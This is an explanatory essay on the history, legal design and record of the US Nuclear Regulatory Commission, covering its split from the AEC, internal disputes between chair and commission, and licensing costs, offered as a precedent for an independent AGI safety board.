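# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for an independent AGI safety board

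## What the NRC is and why it was made independent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and civilian uses of radioactive materials. It opened in January 1975 as an independent commission, a type of federal agency led by several members who serve fixed, staggered terms with some independence from the president. As of 2025, it regulated 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*).

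Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. One proposal for governing it is a public safety board with power to license, restrict or stop it, and the NRC is a precedent for such a board. Does the NRC's history support giving an independent board that kind of power over a dangerous technology?

Critics accuse the NRC of regulatory capture, meaning that its decisions come to favor the industry's interest over the public's. They also accuse it of over-caution, meaning that it blocks useful reactors to avoid remote risks, and of answering to nobody, since voters don't elect its commissioners and the law long stopped presidents from dismissing them at will. Capture and over-caution are opposite failings, but the NRC has been accused of both at once. By the late 1990s, it looked to Congress "both captured and capricious" (Longstreth,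 Saunders et al., *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). Its independent design is now in doubt, because President Trump ordered an overhaul of the agency in 2025 and fired one of its commissioners, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of job protection on which its independence had rested.

### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the NRC in reaction to its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC was founded in 1946, when atomic energy was a government monopoly and mostly a weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and required the same five-member commission to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these tasks "proved to be incompatible"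 inside one agency. Both were NRC staff historians, with some reason to favour the split, but they are fair to the AEC. Its officials knew that an accident could destroy the industry, and never claimed that accidents were impossible. Congress was also impatient, and members threatened to make the AEC build reactors itself if private firms held back. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new technology at birth.

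This affected how the AEC handled a 1956 application by a group of utilities to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far less familiar than water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, told the AEC in an internal report that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the review was still open, AEC chair Lewis Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the ACRS's doubts. The AEC then offered its congressional overseers the report only if they kept it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan.

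In August the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" construction permit, with Murray dissenting. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies eventually melted. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues note that the accident did not seriously test the plant's layers of protection. The case is good evidence of how the AEC weighed its two jobs, but much weaker evidence that the public came close to harm.

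Congressional staff then considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit qualified people. Congress settled for more openness instead. In 1957 it wrote the ACRS into law, made the committee's reports on licence applications public and required public hearings on reactor applications.

That held for about a decade, until utilities began ordering many more reactors, and much larger ones. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. The larger reactors also raised a new worry that if one lost its cooling water, the core might melt and break through the containment building, which had until then been the last line of defence. Safety came to depend on emergency cooling systems, which few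 experiments had tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from safety research on existing designs to development of the fast breeder reactor.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small tests on an electrically heated mock core that was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a power reactor's core. They let the coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water, but about 90 percent of that water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The mock-up was a poor match for a real reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC's response did the agency more damage than the result did. It tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress, and it rushed out interim rules before its task force had finished studying the problem. When it finally held hearings, they lasted 135 days, filled more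 than 22,000 pages of transcript and revealed that its own experts disagreed about the rules.

Environmental disputes also hurt the AEC. It declined to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes, saying its legal authority covered only radiation. It opposed bills to widen that authority unless coal plants faced the same rule, because it feared nuclear power would become less competitive. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". By then critics were saying that having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse". That autumn a new chair, James Schlesinger, told an industry audience to stop expecting the AEC to fight its battles and said the agency should act as a referee.

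### The split of 1974

By 1973 the AEC's own director of regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, was telling Congress that it was time to separate the two functions. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The AEC's budget also supported separation. In 1974, regulation received $54 million, or 14 percent, of the $386 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors, up from under 4 percent in 1969. The division employed 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff.

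Concern about safety was only part of the motive for splitting up the AEC. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency partly because he expected it to license plants faster. People who thought the AEC was too soft on industry and people who thought it was too slow could therefore support the same reform, although it could not satisfy both groups.

The original bill would have done little more than rename the AEC's regulatory side. The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected that regulators without their own researchers would still depend on scientists working for the agency that promoted nuclear power, so it added a safety research office to the bill. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Act replaced the AEC with two agencies, which opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The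 NRC took over licensing and regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and weapons, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The separation had limits. Nearly all of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC's regulatory division and brought its habits. The NRC regulates civilian reactors, but the Department of Energy authorises most of its own research reactors, and the president can exempt military ones. Ponangi and Lutz observe that the government therefore continued to both promote and oversee the reactors it used itself.

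### The legal design

The U.S. Congress's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) calls the NRC "an independent regulatory commission" and gives that phrase its practical meaning through rules about who sits on it and for how long. They are all in section 201:

- The commission has five members. The president nominates them and the Senate must confirm them.
- No more than three may belong to the same political party.
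- Each serves five years, with terms starting on 1 July. The first five members had terms of one to five years, so that one seat would come open every year.
- A quorum, the smallest number who must take part for the commission to act, is three. Each member has one vote and a majority of those present decides, so two votes can be enough.
- The president picks one member as chair and can replace the chair, as chair, at any time.
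- The president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Disagreement over policy is not on that list.

Together these rules mostly delay a president's control of the commission rather than prevent it. If a new president waits for terms to expire, one seat opens each summer, so the president's appointees do not form a majority until the third summer in office, and even then the party limit applies. On the first day, however, a president can name a new chair from among the sitting members, and the chair runs the agency's administration.

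Section 201 requires commissioners to be US citizens and bars them from any other job, but it does not require knowledge of reactors. The Senate committee had wanted reactor safety, health science and environmental science all represented on the commission, but that condition is not in the statute.

### Adequate protection, and who applies it

The standard the NRC applies comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which predates the agency. Section 182 directs the agency to gather enough information from an applicant to find that a plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act does not define "adequate", so the agency has to work out what the word means through its rules and its decisions on particular plants.

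Adequate protection has never meant zero risk. In its early years, the AEC asked for "reasonable assurance" that a plant could run "without undue risk" to the public. The chair of the ACRS told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment", which left open whose judgment it should be. In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it considers safety measures beyond that level.

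Until January 2025, the NRC's mission statement included the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". At Congress's direction, the agency then adopted a new statement about protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The licensing standard did not change, because a mission statement cannot amend a statute, but staff can infer something from the new wording about how their leaders want them to interpret that standard.

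Those staff, mostly career engineers, scientists and inspectors, do most of the agency's work, reviewing applications, drafting rules and inspecting plants. There were more than 4,000 of them in 2010, but the agency shrank after an expected wave of new reactors didn't arrive. The ACRS still gives a second, outside opinion on every reactor licence application. When someone formally challenges an application, a panel of judges from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the case, and the commissioners can review the ruling.

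### The arguments over insulation

Insulation is the set of legal and practical arrangements that keep elected officials from directing or dismissing a regulator's leaders. The usual argument for it is that elected officials have reason to discount harm that comes after they leave office. A reactor licence can run for 40 years, while a president serves at most eight. The benefits of approving a plant quickly, such as jobs, investment and a groundbreaking ceremony, arrive while the official who pushed for it is still in office. A serious accident is unlikely in any given year and will probably happen after that official has left. A commissioner with a fixed term and no election to win has less reason to discount that later harm.

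Another argument for independence is public trust. People who live near a reactor cannot check its safety analysis themselves, so they have to rely on someone else's judgment, and they have less reason to trust an official whom the reactor's promoters can fire. Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors built, warn that reforms which damage public confidence in the NRC could also hurt the industry by driving away public support and investors. The NRC (2014) credits the 1974 split with "ensuring credible oversight", though an agency's praise for its own founding is weak evidence.

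The AEC is the standard example of why regulators should be kept separate from promoters. This principle is now a treaty obligation under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States ratified in 1999 and which requires "an effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. But separation from promoters is different from insulation from the president. The AEC was a five-member commission like the NRC, and its mandate and pressure from Congress distorted its judgment more than orders from the White House did. A safety-only agency whose head the president could fire at will would avoid the AEC's conflict on paper, but whether it did so in practice would depend on whether the president promoted nuclear energy. If the White House sets targets for new reactors, an agency it controls is in something like the AEC's position.

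The argument against insulating the NRC is that it gives unelected people power over questions that belong to voters. Engineers can estimate how likely a core is to melt, but they have no special standing to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in exchange for electricity, and applying the "adequate protection" standard requires that decision. On this view, a president elected on a promise to build reactors should be able to appoint people who will license them and replace those who won't. Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025) reproduces a White House spokeswoman's statement to National Public Radio, which defended the 2025 dismissal on similar grounds, saying that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

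Opponents also argue that insulated regulators have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for accidents but rarely for plants that never get built or for pollution from the energy sources used instead. In his 2025 order on the NRC, President Trump accused the agency of ignoring the risks of other energy sources. A president has to answer for electricity prices as well as accidents, and so might strike a better balance. Insulating the agency from the president also doesn't make it independent of the industry, whose engineers and lawyers deal with it every working day. If commissioners grow too close to the companies they regulate, a president who can dismiss them only for neglect or malfeasance may be unable to remove them.

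Defenders of the NRC's independence reply that elected officials still have plenty of control over it, because Congress writes its statutes and sets its budget, and the Senate confirms its members. Courts can also overturn its decisions. Critics answer that voters can't easily use control that is divided among so many people. Someone angry about a licensing decision can vote against a president who had no say in it, or against one of the 535 members of Congress.

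## Who decides inside the NRC: the chair or the full commission

Insulating a commission from the president does not settle who runs it from day to day. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave every NRC member, including the chair, "equal responsibility and authority in all decisions and actions", but it also made the chair the principal executive officer. Equal votes make it hard for one person to redirect the agency, but they also slow decisions and leave the staff with five bosses. A strong chair can act within the hour. However, the president can replace the chair at any time, so shifting power from the commission to the chair also gives the president more influence over the agency.

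### Three Mile Island

The first serious test came on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the NRC handled the emergency badly. On the third day, its staff misunderstood a radiation reading and advised the state to evacuate people nearby. The NRC's chair, Joseph Hendrie, then told the governor that people should stay indoors, but within hours agreed that pregnant women and young children should leave.

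President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, recommended replacing the five-member commission with a new agency under a single administrator. The administrator would have a long term, but the president could remove them at any time. The chapter of the inquiry's report titled *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found no "well-thought-out, integrated system" for assuring safety at the NRC, and little sign that repeated earlier studies had improved anything. It also criticised the agency for having its leaders in Washington while most of their staff worked in the Maryland suburbs. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 that nobody was really managing the agency, and also favoured a single administrator.

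Supporters of a single administrator argued that it would make clear who gave the orders and who was to blame for failures. Under five equal commissioners, staff had to give each member's requests the same weight. *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, describes them handling hundreds of duplicate requests with no order of priority. It also wrongly implies that every major study of the period favoured a single administrator. *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, criticised the commissioners for failing to set measurable goals or define their own role, but judged a commission better than one person at deciding policy. GAO wanted a stronger chair only for daily operations.

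Carter chose much the same course. In the White House's *Message of the President*, he listed policy, rulemaking and adjudication as functions that "should have collegial deliberation". A Senate report on his plan gave four reasons for keeping the commission: it would insulate decisions from party politics, staggered terms would prevent abrupt changes, group deliberation would produce better reasoning, and the agency was using power that Congress had delegated. Carter also wanted someone to answer for the agency's management, and his argument, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, was that the public could then hold "one individual—the Chairman—accountable" for carrying out the commission's policies.

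That was a reasonable reading of the accident. The NRC's failures that week were in command and communication, which is a good argument for putting one person in charge during an emergency. They are much weaker evidence about whether one person should write the safety rules.

### The 1980 plan, power by power

Carter sent his plan to Congress in March 1980 and amended it in May. The House voted down an attempt to block it, and it took effect that year. The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) divides the work as follows:

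| Function | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, rules, orders and adjudication | Commission, by majority vote | In "an area of doubt", a majority decides whether a matter belongs here |
| Administration and supervision of staff | Chair, who must delegate much of it to the executive director for operations | The commission's policies bind both of them |
| Budget | Chair drafts the estimate and later controls spending | Commission approves the division of funds among major programmes |
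| Most top staff appointments | Chair proposes, commission approves | Any commissioner can propose a removal, which the commission must approve |
| Public statements, press office and congressional office | Chair | None beyond the commission's general policies |
| Emergencies at a plant, or involving materials, that the NRC regulates | Chair alone | Chair must follow the commission's guidelines, inform members as far as possible and report fully afterwards |

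The chair and executive director must also keep the commission "fully and currently informed". Any employee who thinks the agency is neglecting a critical safety problem may go directly to a commissioner.

The commission opposed the original version. In a statement that its then chair, John Ahearne, delivered to Congress, it warned of "a minority Chairman who can frustrate the will of the Commission majority". An outvoted chair could shape staff proposals before the commissioners saw them and enforcement after they had voted. The commission added that, because presidents choose the chair, White House influence over the NRC would increase out of public view. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne, Chairman, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Ahearne made clear that he disagreed with his colleagues and would have preferred a single head.

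Carter's amendments met some of these objections. They gave the commission a say over four more senior posts, including the executive director, and added the duty to keep members informed. The commissioners had also asked for the right to take up any agency matter by majority vote, but they got it only for doubtful cases.

The plan left the quorum at three members. If four members vote and split two–two, the commission makes no decision and the lower ruling usually stands. The quorum applies only to the commission's own decisions, so the chair can supervise staff, spend approved money or direct the response to an emergency without a vote.

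### Jaczko and Yucca Mountain

For most of the next 30 years, chairs and commissioners got along under the plan. The exception was Shirley Jackson, who chaired the NRC in the late 1990s, interpreted her powers broadly and clashed with her colleagues over them. In May 2009, President Obama made Gregory Jaczko chair. Jaczko was a physicist who had worked for Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader from Nevada, who had long opposed plans to bury the country's most radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in that state.

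Congress had named Yucca Mountain as the only candidate site, and in 2008 the Department of Energy applied to the NRC for permission to build a nuclear waste repository there. By law the NRC had three years to decide. In March 2010 the department, now under Obama, asked to withdraw the application. NRC judges ruled that the department had no authority to do so, and the commissioners began voting on whether to uphold the ruling.

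While that vote was still open, Jaczko stopped the staff's review. Congress had not passed a budget for 2011 and had told agencies to carry on broadly as in 2010. On 4 October 2010, a memo written on instructions from Jaczko's office told staff to follow the proposed 2011 budget instead, which called for "orderly closure" of the Yucca work. Jaczko then ordered them to stop writing the safety evaluation report, which would give their findings on whether the repository met NRC rules. According to a statement from the Republican-led House Science Committee, staff had already concluded that it did. Jaczko treated the order as a spending decision, which the 1980 plan gives to the chair, but most of his colleagues thought it was a policy decision.

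The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated for seven months and found in June 2011 that Jaczko had acted within his budget powers, with the support of the NRC's general counsel. But he also found that Jaczko had not been open with the other four commissioners and had given three of them differing amounts of information. William Ostendorff heard the plan in full and objected. William Magwood said he never learned that work on the safety report would stop, and that when he complained, Jaczko replied that he should have asked. Bell's testimony appears in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012).

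The commission could order staff to continue, and Ostendorff proposed this two days after the memo. Two members declined to vote, so the proposal failed and the decision stayed with Jaczko. Ostendorff's chief of staff, Ho Nieh, later told House investigators that Magwood had attributed his abstention to political pressure from Jaczko. Nieh had heard this second-hand, from Ostendorff and from Magwood's chief of staff.

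The separate vote on the judges' ruling also stalled. Jaczko voted in August 2010, withdrew his vote within days and voted again in late October. The commission did not announce until September 2011 that it was evenly split, and then had the judges wind up the case for lack of money.

In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko*, Jaczko said that Bell's findings confirmed that he had followed the law and used his proper authority. Bell gave this some support when he told Congress that he had found nothing illegal and no sign that Obama had contacted Jaczko about the review. Bell also agreed that Congress had in effect vindicated the budget decision by later funding only the programme's closure. Jaczko's defence is weaker on the duty to keep the commission fully informed. When members of Congress pressed this point, one of Bell's deputies conceded that Jaczko's conduct could be seen as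 contrary to the statute's intent. Bell's office had not taken outside legal advice on the question.

In August 2013, in *In re Aiken County*, the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the NRC by two votes to one to resume the halted review. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an agency cannot ignore a duty Congress has imposed merely because it or the president disagrees with the policy. The NRC still had about $11 million to spend on the review, but Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought that sum too small to achieve anything useful. Staff completed the safety report in January 2015, but the project has not gone ahead.

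Bell examined whether the chair could stop the work without the commission, while the court considered whether the NRC could stop it at all. The NRC would therefore have lost the case even if all five commissioners had voted to stop the work.

### Fukushima and the commissioners' revolt

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Jaczko, the NRC chair, directed the agency's response for about two months, and his colleagues questioned whether he could use emergency powers over a foreign plant that the NRC didn't regulate. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that he had not exceeded his authority, because his ordinary powers as chief executive and spokesman covered his actions. It also found that he had made reasonable efforts to keep the others informed. A report from the Office of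 Ed Markey (2011), a Democratic congressman for whom Jaczko had once worked, had already defended him on that point and cited an earlier chair's use of emergency powers as a precedent.

But Jaczko never said clearly whether he was using the emergency powers, even when investigators, a commissioner and members of Congress asked him. A chair who uses those powers must report afterwards, and commissioners can't enforce that requirement if they don't know whether the chair has used them.

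A larger fight followed over what American plants should change. In July 2011 an NRC task force made 12 recommendations but found that US plants posed no imminent risk. The agency's two most senior career managers submitted a paper suggesting that the commissioners hear from the industry, the public and other staff before acting. Jaczko made them withdraw it and resubmit it without that suggestion. He wanted decisions within 90 days. When the other commissioners rejected his timetable at a meeting on 18 July, he walked out and presented it at the National Press Club that afternoon.

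Jaczko again had a reasonable argument, which was that the NRC's voting system let commissioners discuss procedure and avoid the safety recommendations. The Inspector General found that withdrawing the paper had broken no internal procedure, and that the commissioners had eventually obtained the missing advice. But this was one of several times that Jaczko had interfered with what staff sent the commissioners. He had also required an official to change a recommendation in another paper, and had at first told staff to stop preparing a third.

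It is unclear whether the 1980 plan allowed this. The Inspector General found that a Senate committee had understood the chair's role as passing staff proposals on, while a House committee had expected the chair to guide and develop them. Investigators also interviewed Carter, who said a chair should forward staff advice unaltered and argue against it separately. Atomic Insights' *President Carter’s opinion of whether Jaczko exceeded authorities granted by Reorganization Act*, a blog post hostile to Jaczko, quotes their account of the interview at length. Carter's recollection 30 years later is good evidence of what he intended, but it cannot settle what Congress thought it was accepting.

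In October 2011 all four of Jaczko's fellow commissioners complained about him to the White House chief of staff. ENR's *The Mess at the NRC* quotes their "grave concerns" about his leadership. Two were Democrats and two were Republicans, and Obama had appointed three of them, so party loyalty doesn't explain the complaint. The Inspector General later identified more than 15 examples of behaviour by Jaczko that discouraged open discussion. Some senior officials had begun to avoid him, though none said they would hesitate to bring him a safety concern. His testimony to Congress also conflicted in five areas with what senior officials told investigators.

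Jaczko announced in May 2012 that he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor, Allison Macfarlane. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* reported that when the Inspector General's findings leaked in June, he said they raised "nothing new of substance". His four colleagues could outvote him, but only Obama could remove him as chair, and Obama had left him in place for the seven months between their letter and his announcement. He was close to being the "minority Chairman" that the commission had warned about in 1980.

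### What a president gains by replacing only the chair

Christopher Hanson chaired the NRC under President Biden. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump made David Wright, a sitting Republican commissioner, the chair. Hanson stayed on as an ordinary member until Trump fired him that June.

Changing the chair required no vacancy, Senate vote or stated reason. It gave Trump no extra vote, and Democrats still held three of the five seats. But the chair he chose now supervised the staff, drafted the budget, proposed senior appointments and spoke for the agency, and would have directed the response to any emergency.

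That summer, the commission nearly lost its quorum. Wright needed to take the oath for a new term, and another Republican, Annie Caputo, was resigning. Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump nominates Ho Nieh to NRC* reported that she would leave only after Wright was back, so that three members would remain.

Trump's next chair was Ho Nieh, the former chief of staff who had testified about Jaczko. Nieh had spent more than 20 years on the NRC's staff before becoming an executive at Southern Nuclear, which runs nuclear plants. The Senate confirmed him on 19 November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026). He took office as a commissioner on 4 December, and Trump made him chair on 8 January 2026. Wright remains a commissioner, and his term runs to 2030.

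Nuclear Engineering International's *Ho Nieh appointed NRC chairman* says that many saw Nieh's replacement of Wright as a way to align the NRC with the administration's energy agenda. That is plausible, but Wright was also Trump's choice, and the switch alone doesn't show that Wright had resisted the White House. Camacho's *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency* (2026) describes Nieh as stressing both the NRC's independence and the president's push to change nuclear regulation. In 2011 Nieh told House investigators that he saw the agency as "a bunch of apolitical nerds outside the beltway".

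Nieh started in a stronger position than Wright had, because Republicans now held three of the five seats. Appointments also matter more when many posts are empty, and Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) says the NRC had an unprecedented number of senior staff vacancies in 2025. A chair who proposes people for such posts can influence the agency long after a president has named a new chair.

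### One administrator or five commissioners

With a single administrator, the NRC would have avoided its arguments over who had decided what, and no chair would have spent months fighting a majority of the commission. But a single administrator could have stopped the Yucca review as quickly as Jaczko did, without owing any colleagues an explanation. Much of what the public knows about Jaczko's conduct came out because four other commissioners had the standing to object. A commission also limits the damage from one bad appointment, since that person has one vote in five.

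But the collegial model fell short of what the Senate had hoped for in 1980. In January 2011, Jaczko's chief of staff suggested to Magwood's office that a vote to continue the Yucca work might leak and look disloyal to the administration. A commission was supposed to keep out this kind of partisan pressure. The commissioners deliberated over the judges' ruling for more than a year and ended in a tie.

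The NRC's record supports putting the chair alone in charge during an emergency, as long as the chair must declare it and account for it afterwards. It supports leaving rules and licensing decisions to the full commission, because they can usually wait for a vote and gain more from the stability of staggered terms. However, a chair can present a policy decision as administration. The 1980 plan lets a majority overrule the chair when this happens, but it works only if commissioners see unedited staff advice and are willing to vote. In October 2010, a majority disagreed with Jaczko's order to stop the Yucca review but failed to overturn it because two of the other four commissioners declined to vote.

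## How reactors are licensed, and the charge of over-caution

Critics who call the NRC over-cautious are mostly complaining about how long its staff take to review applications, how much they ask for and what that costs. A company that wants to build a reactor goes through much the same steps whichever set of rules it applies under:

1. Before filing, the company can hold talks with the staff. These are voluntary, and they let the staff learn an unfamiliar design and settle some questions early.
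2. The company files its application. Staff check whether it is complete enough for them to review on a predictable schedule, and they can turn it away if it isn't.
3. Staff review the safety of the design. They examine the company's internal documents in audits and send written questions, known as requests for additional information, which the company must answer on the record.
4. Staff also assess the plant's effects on the environment, usually at the same time.
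5. The ACRS gives its outside opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing.
6. Staff publish a final safety evaluation, and the NRC grants or denies the licence.

Under the oldest route, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, a company first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design and later applies for a separate operating licence. It can start building early, but it may spend billions before it learns whether the NRC will let it run the plant.

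In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which offers a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. A designer can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility can get early approval for a site, so that later applicants don't have to argue those points again. But the applicant must have a complete design before construction starts. That suits a utility ordering a familiar model better than a start-up with a new one, which helps to explain why several recent developers of new designs have chosen the older route of construction permits.

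Part 53, the newest licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026. The older rules were developed around water-cooled reactors and require, for example, that a plant's safety functions survive the failure of any single component. Under Part 53, a designer can instead set safety goals and use estimates of accident risk to show the design meets them. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026), from a centre-right think tank, calls the change a critical milestone, but it wrongly says the old rules covered only water-cooled reactors, since the NRC used them to approve construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. A weakness of the new approach is that risk estimates depend on records of how parts fail, and a new design has few.

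### Paying by the hour

The NRC bills applicants for the hours its staff spend on their cases. According to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), six design certifications averaged 179,395 staff hours and ranged from 108,000 to 257,104. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to about $57 million. Combined licences averaged 89,261 hours, or about $28 million, plus $5 million for contractors.

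President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), accuses the agency of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". This gets the incentive slightly wrong. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and existing plants cover most of what applicants don't pay, so a slow review doesn't make the agency richer. The real problem is that the applicant, not the reviewer, pays for each additional question and is in a poor position to refuse it. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, contrasts this with the federal approval of gas projects, which Congress funds and which costs developers thousands of dollars rather than tens of millions.

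Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have paid $148 an hour for certain work instead of the full $318. This makes reviews cheaper for them but gives the staff no reason to finish sooner. The NRC has also proposed fixed caps on some fees. Caps would give the staff a reason to finish sooner, since the agency couldn't bill for hours beyond the cap, but might also lead them to stop asking questions once they reach it.

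### "Only two reactors"

Trump's order says that of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978, "only two reactors have entered into commercial operation". Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 that were later completed. The count of two is correct (Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024), but it leaves out dozens of reactors that began construction earlier and got their operating licences from the NRC after 1978. The last of these, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, started up in 2016.

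The number of reactors built is weak evidence that the NRC blocked new ones. By 2022 the agency had completed combined-licence reviews for 14 reactors, but utilities started building only four of them. Two were at Vogtle, and the other two were at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where the owners gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Two of the remaining ten were planned for Turkey Point in Florida, where CSIS's *White House Executive Orders Target Ambitious Nuclear Deployment in the United States* notes that the utility has permission to build but hasn't begun. The American Action Forum attributes the unbuilt projects to cost and other factors. But it also counts only eight approvals from 20 applications under the 1989 rules, and slow reviews may have helped end some of the other 12.

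For much of the period since 1978, the NRC also had no new reactors to authorise. *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes how orders dried up after Three Mile Island. But Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that 40 percent of US nuclear cancellations came before the accident, when the industry already faced unpredictable growth in demand and changing competition.

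Interest rates also matter more for reactors than for most power plants. A reactor earns nothing until it runs, so its owner pays interest throughout construction. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, cites a figure of 46 percent for interest's average share of the upfront cost of a US reactor, though the figure comes from a study the paper criticises. A delay therefore costs more when rates are high, whether it comes from a new safety rule or a late delivery of steel. Expected demand also affects how fast reactors are built. Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices*, found that construction went faster where future economic growth was higher.

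The NRC may still be to blame, since utilities may have stopped ordering plants partly because they expected regulation to make them unaffordable. Judging that requires knowing why plants became so expensive.

### How much of the cost is regulation?

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus made a prominent case in 2016 that rising costs aren't inherent in nuclear power. Two of them worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear energy. Its *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their study. The study covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. It used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in one night. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere, while costs in South Korea fell steadily.

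US reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, according to figures Pielke takes from the study. He mainly blames the NRC's power to order design changes during construction. This plausibly explains part of the increase, since the NRC used that power widely after the accident. But comparing plants from before and after the accident can't separate its effects from those of other changes, and the study doesn't estimate how much of the increase was due to regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's own summary mentions dozens of probable causes, including a lack of standard designs, weak demand and the number of companies involved.

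Koomey and colleagues replied that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. They also said the French figures, which came from a national audit, understated total construction costs by more than 30 percent, and they criticized the use of South Korean figures that came from that country's nuclear utility with no independent check. They argued that, with South Korea excluded, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s in the study's own data.

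Gilbert and colleagues cited separate data on 180 reactors in seven countries. More than 97 percent had gone over budget, with a median overrun of 65 percent. The average overrun was 117 percent for nuclear plants, compared with 13 percent for thermal plants such as coal and gas, and 1 percent for solar. Reactors went over budget under several national regulators, so the NRC can't be the whole explanation. Neither reply estimates how much regulation contributed, although Koomey and colleagues accept that stricter rules after Three Mile Island raised costs.

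In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) came closest to measuring how much safety rules raised costs. They found that the cost of US plants more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity, and that costs rose even when companies repeated a standard design. They then split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database they used listed many possible reasons, including new safety rules, constant redesign, rework and low morale, but not how much each contributed.

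They also modelled why the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety inspections and quality checks that interrupted work on site, and about another 30 percent to research and development, mostly changes to the design. They attributed the rest to workers getting less done for other reasons, such as waiting for tools and materials.

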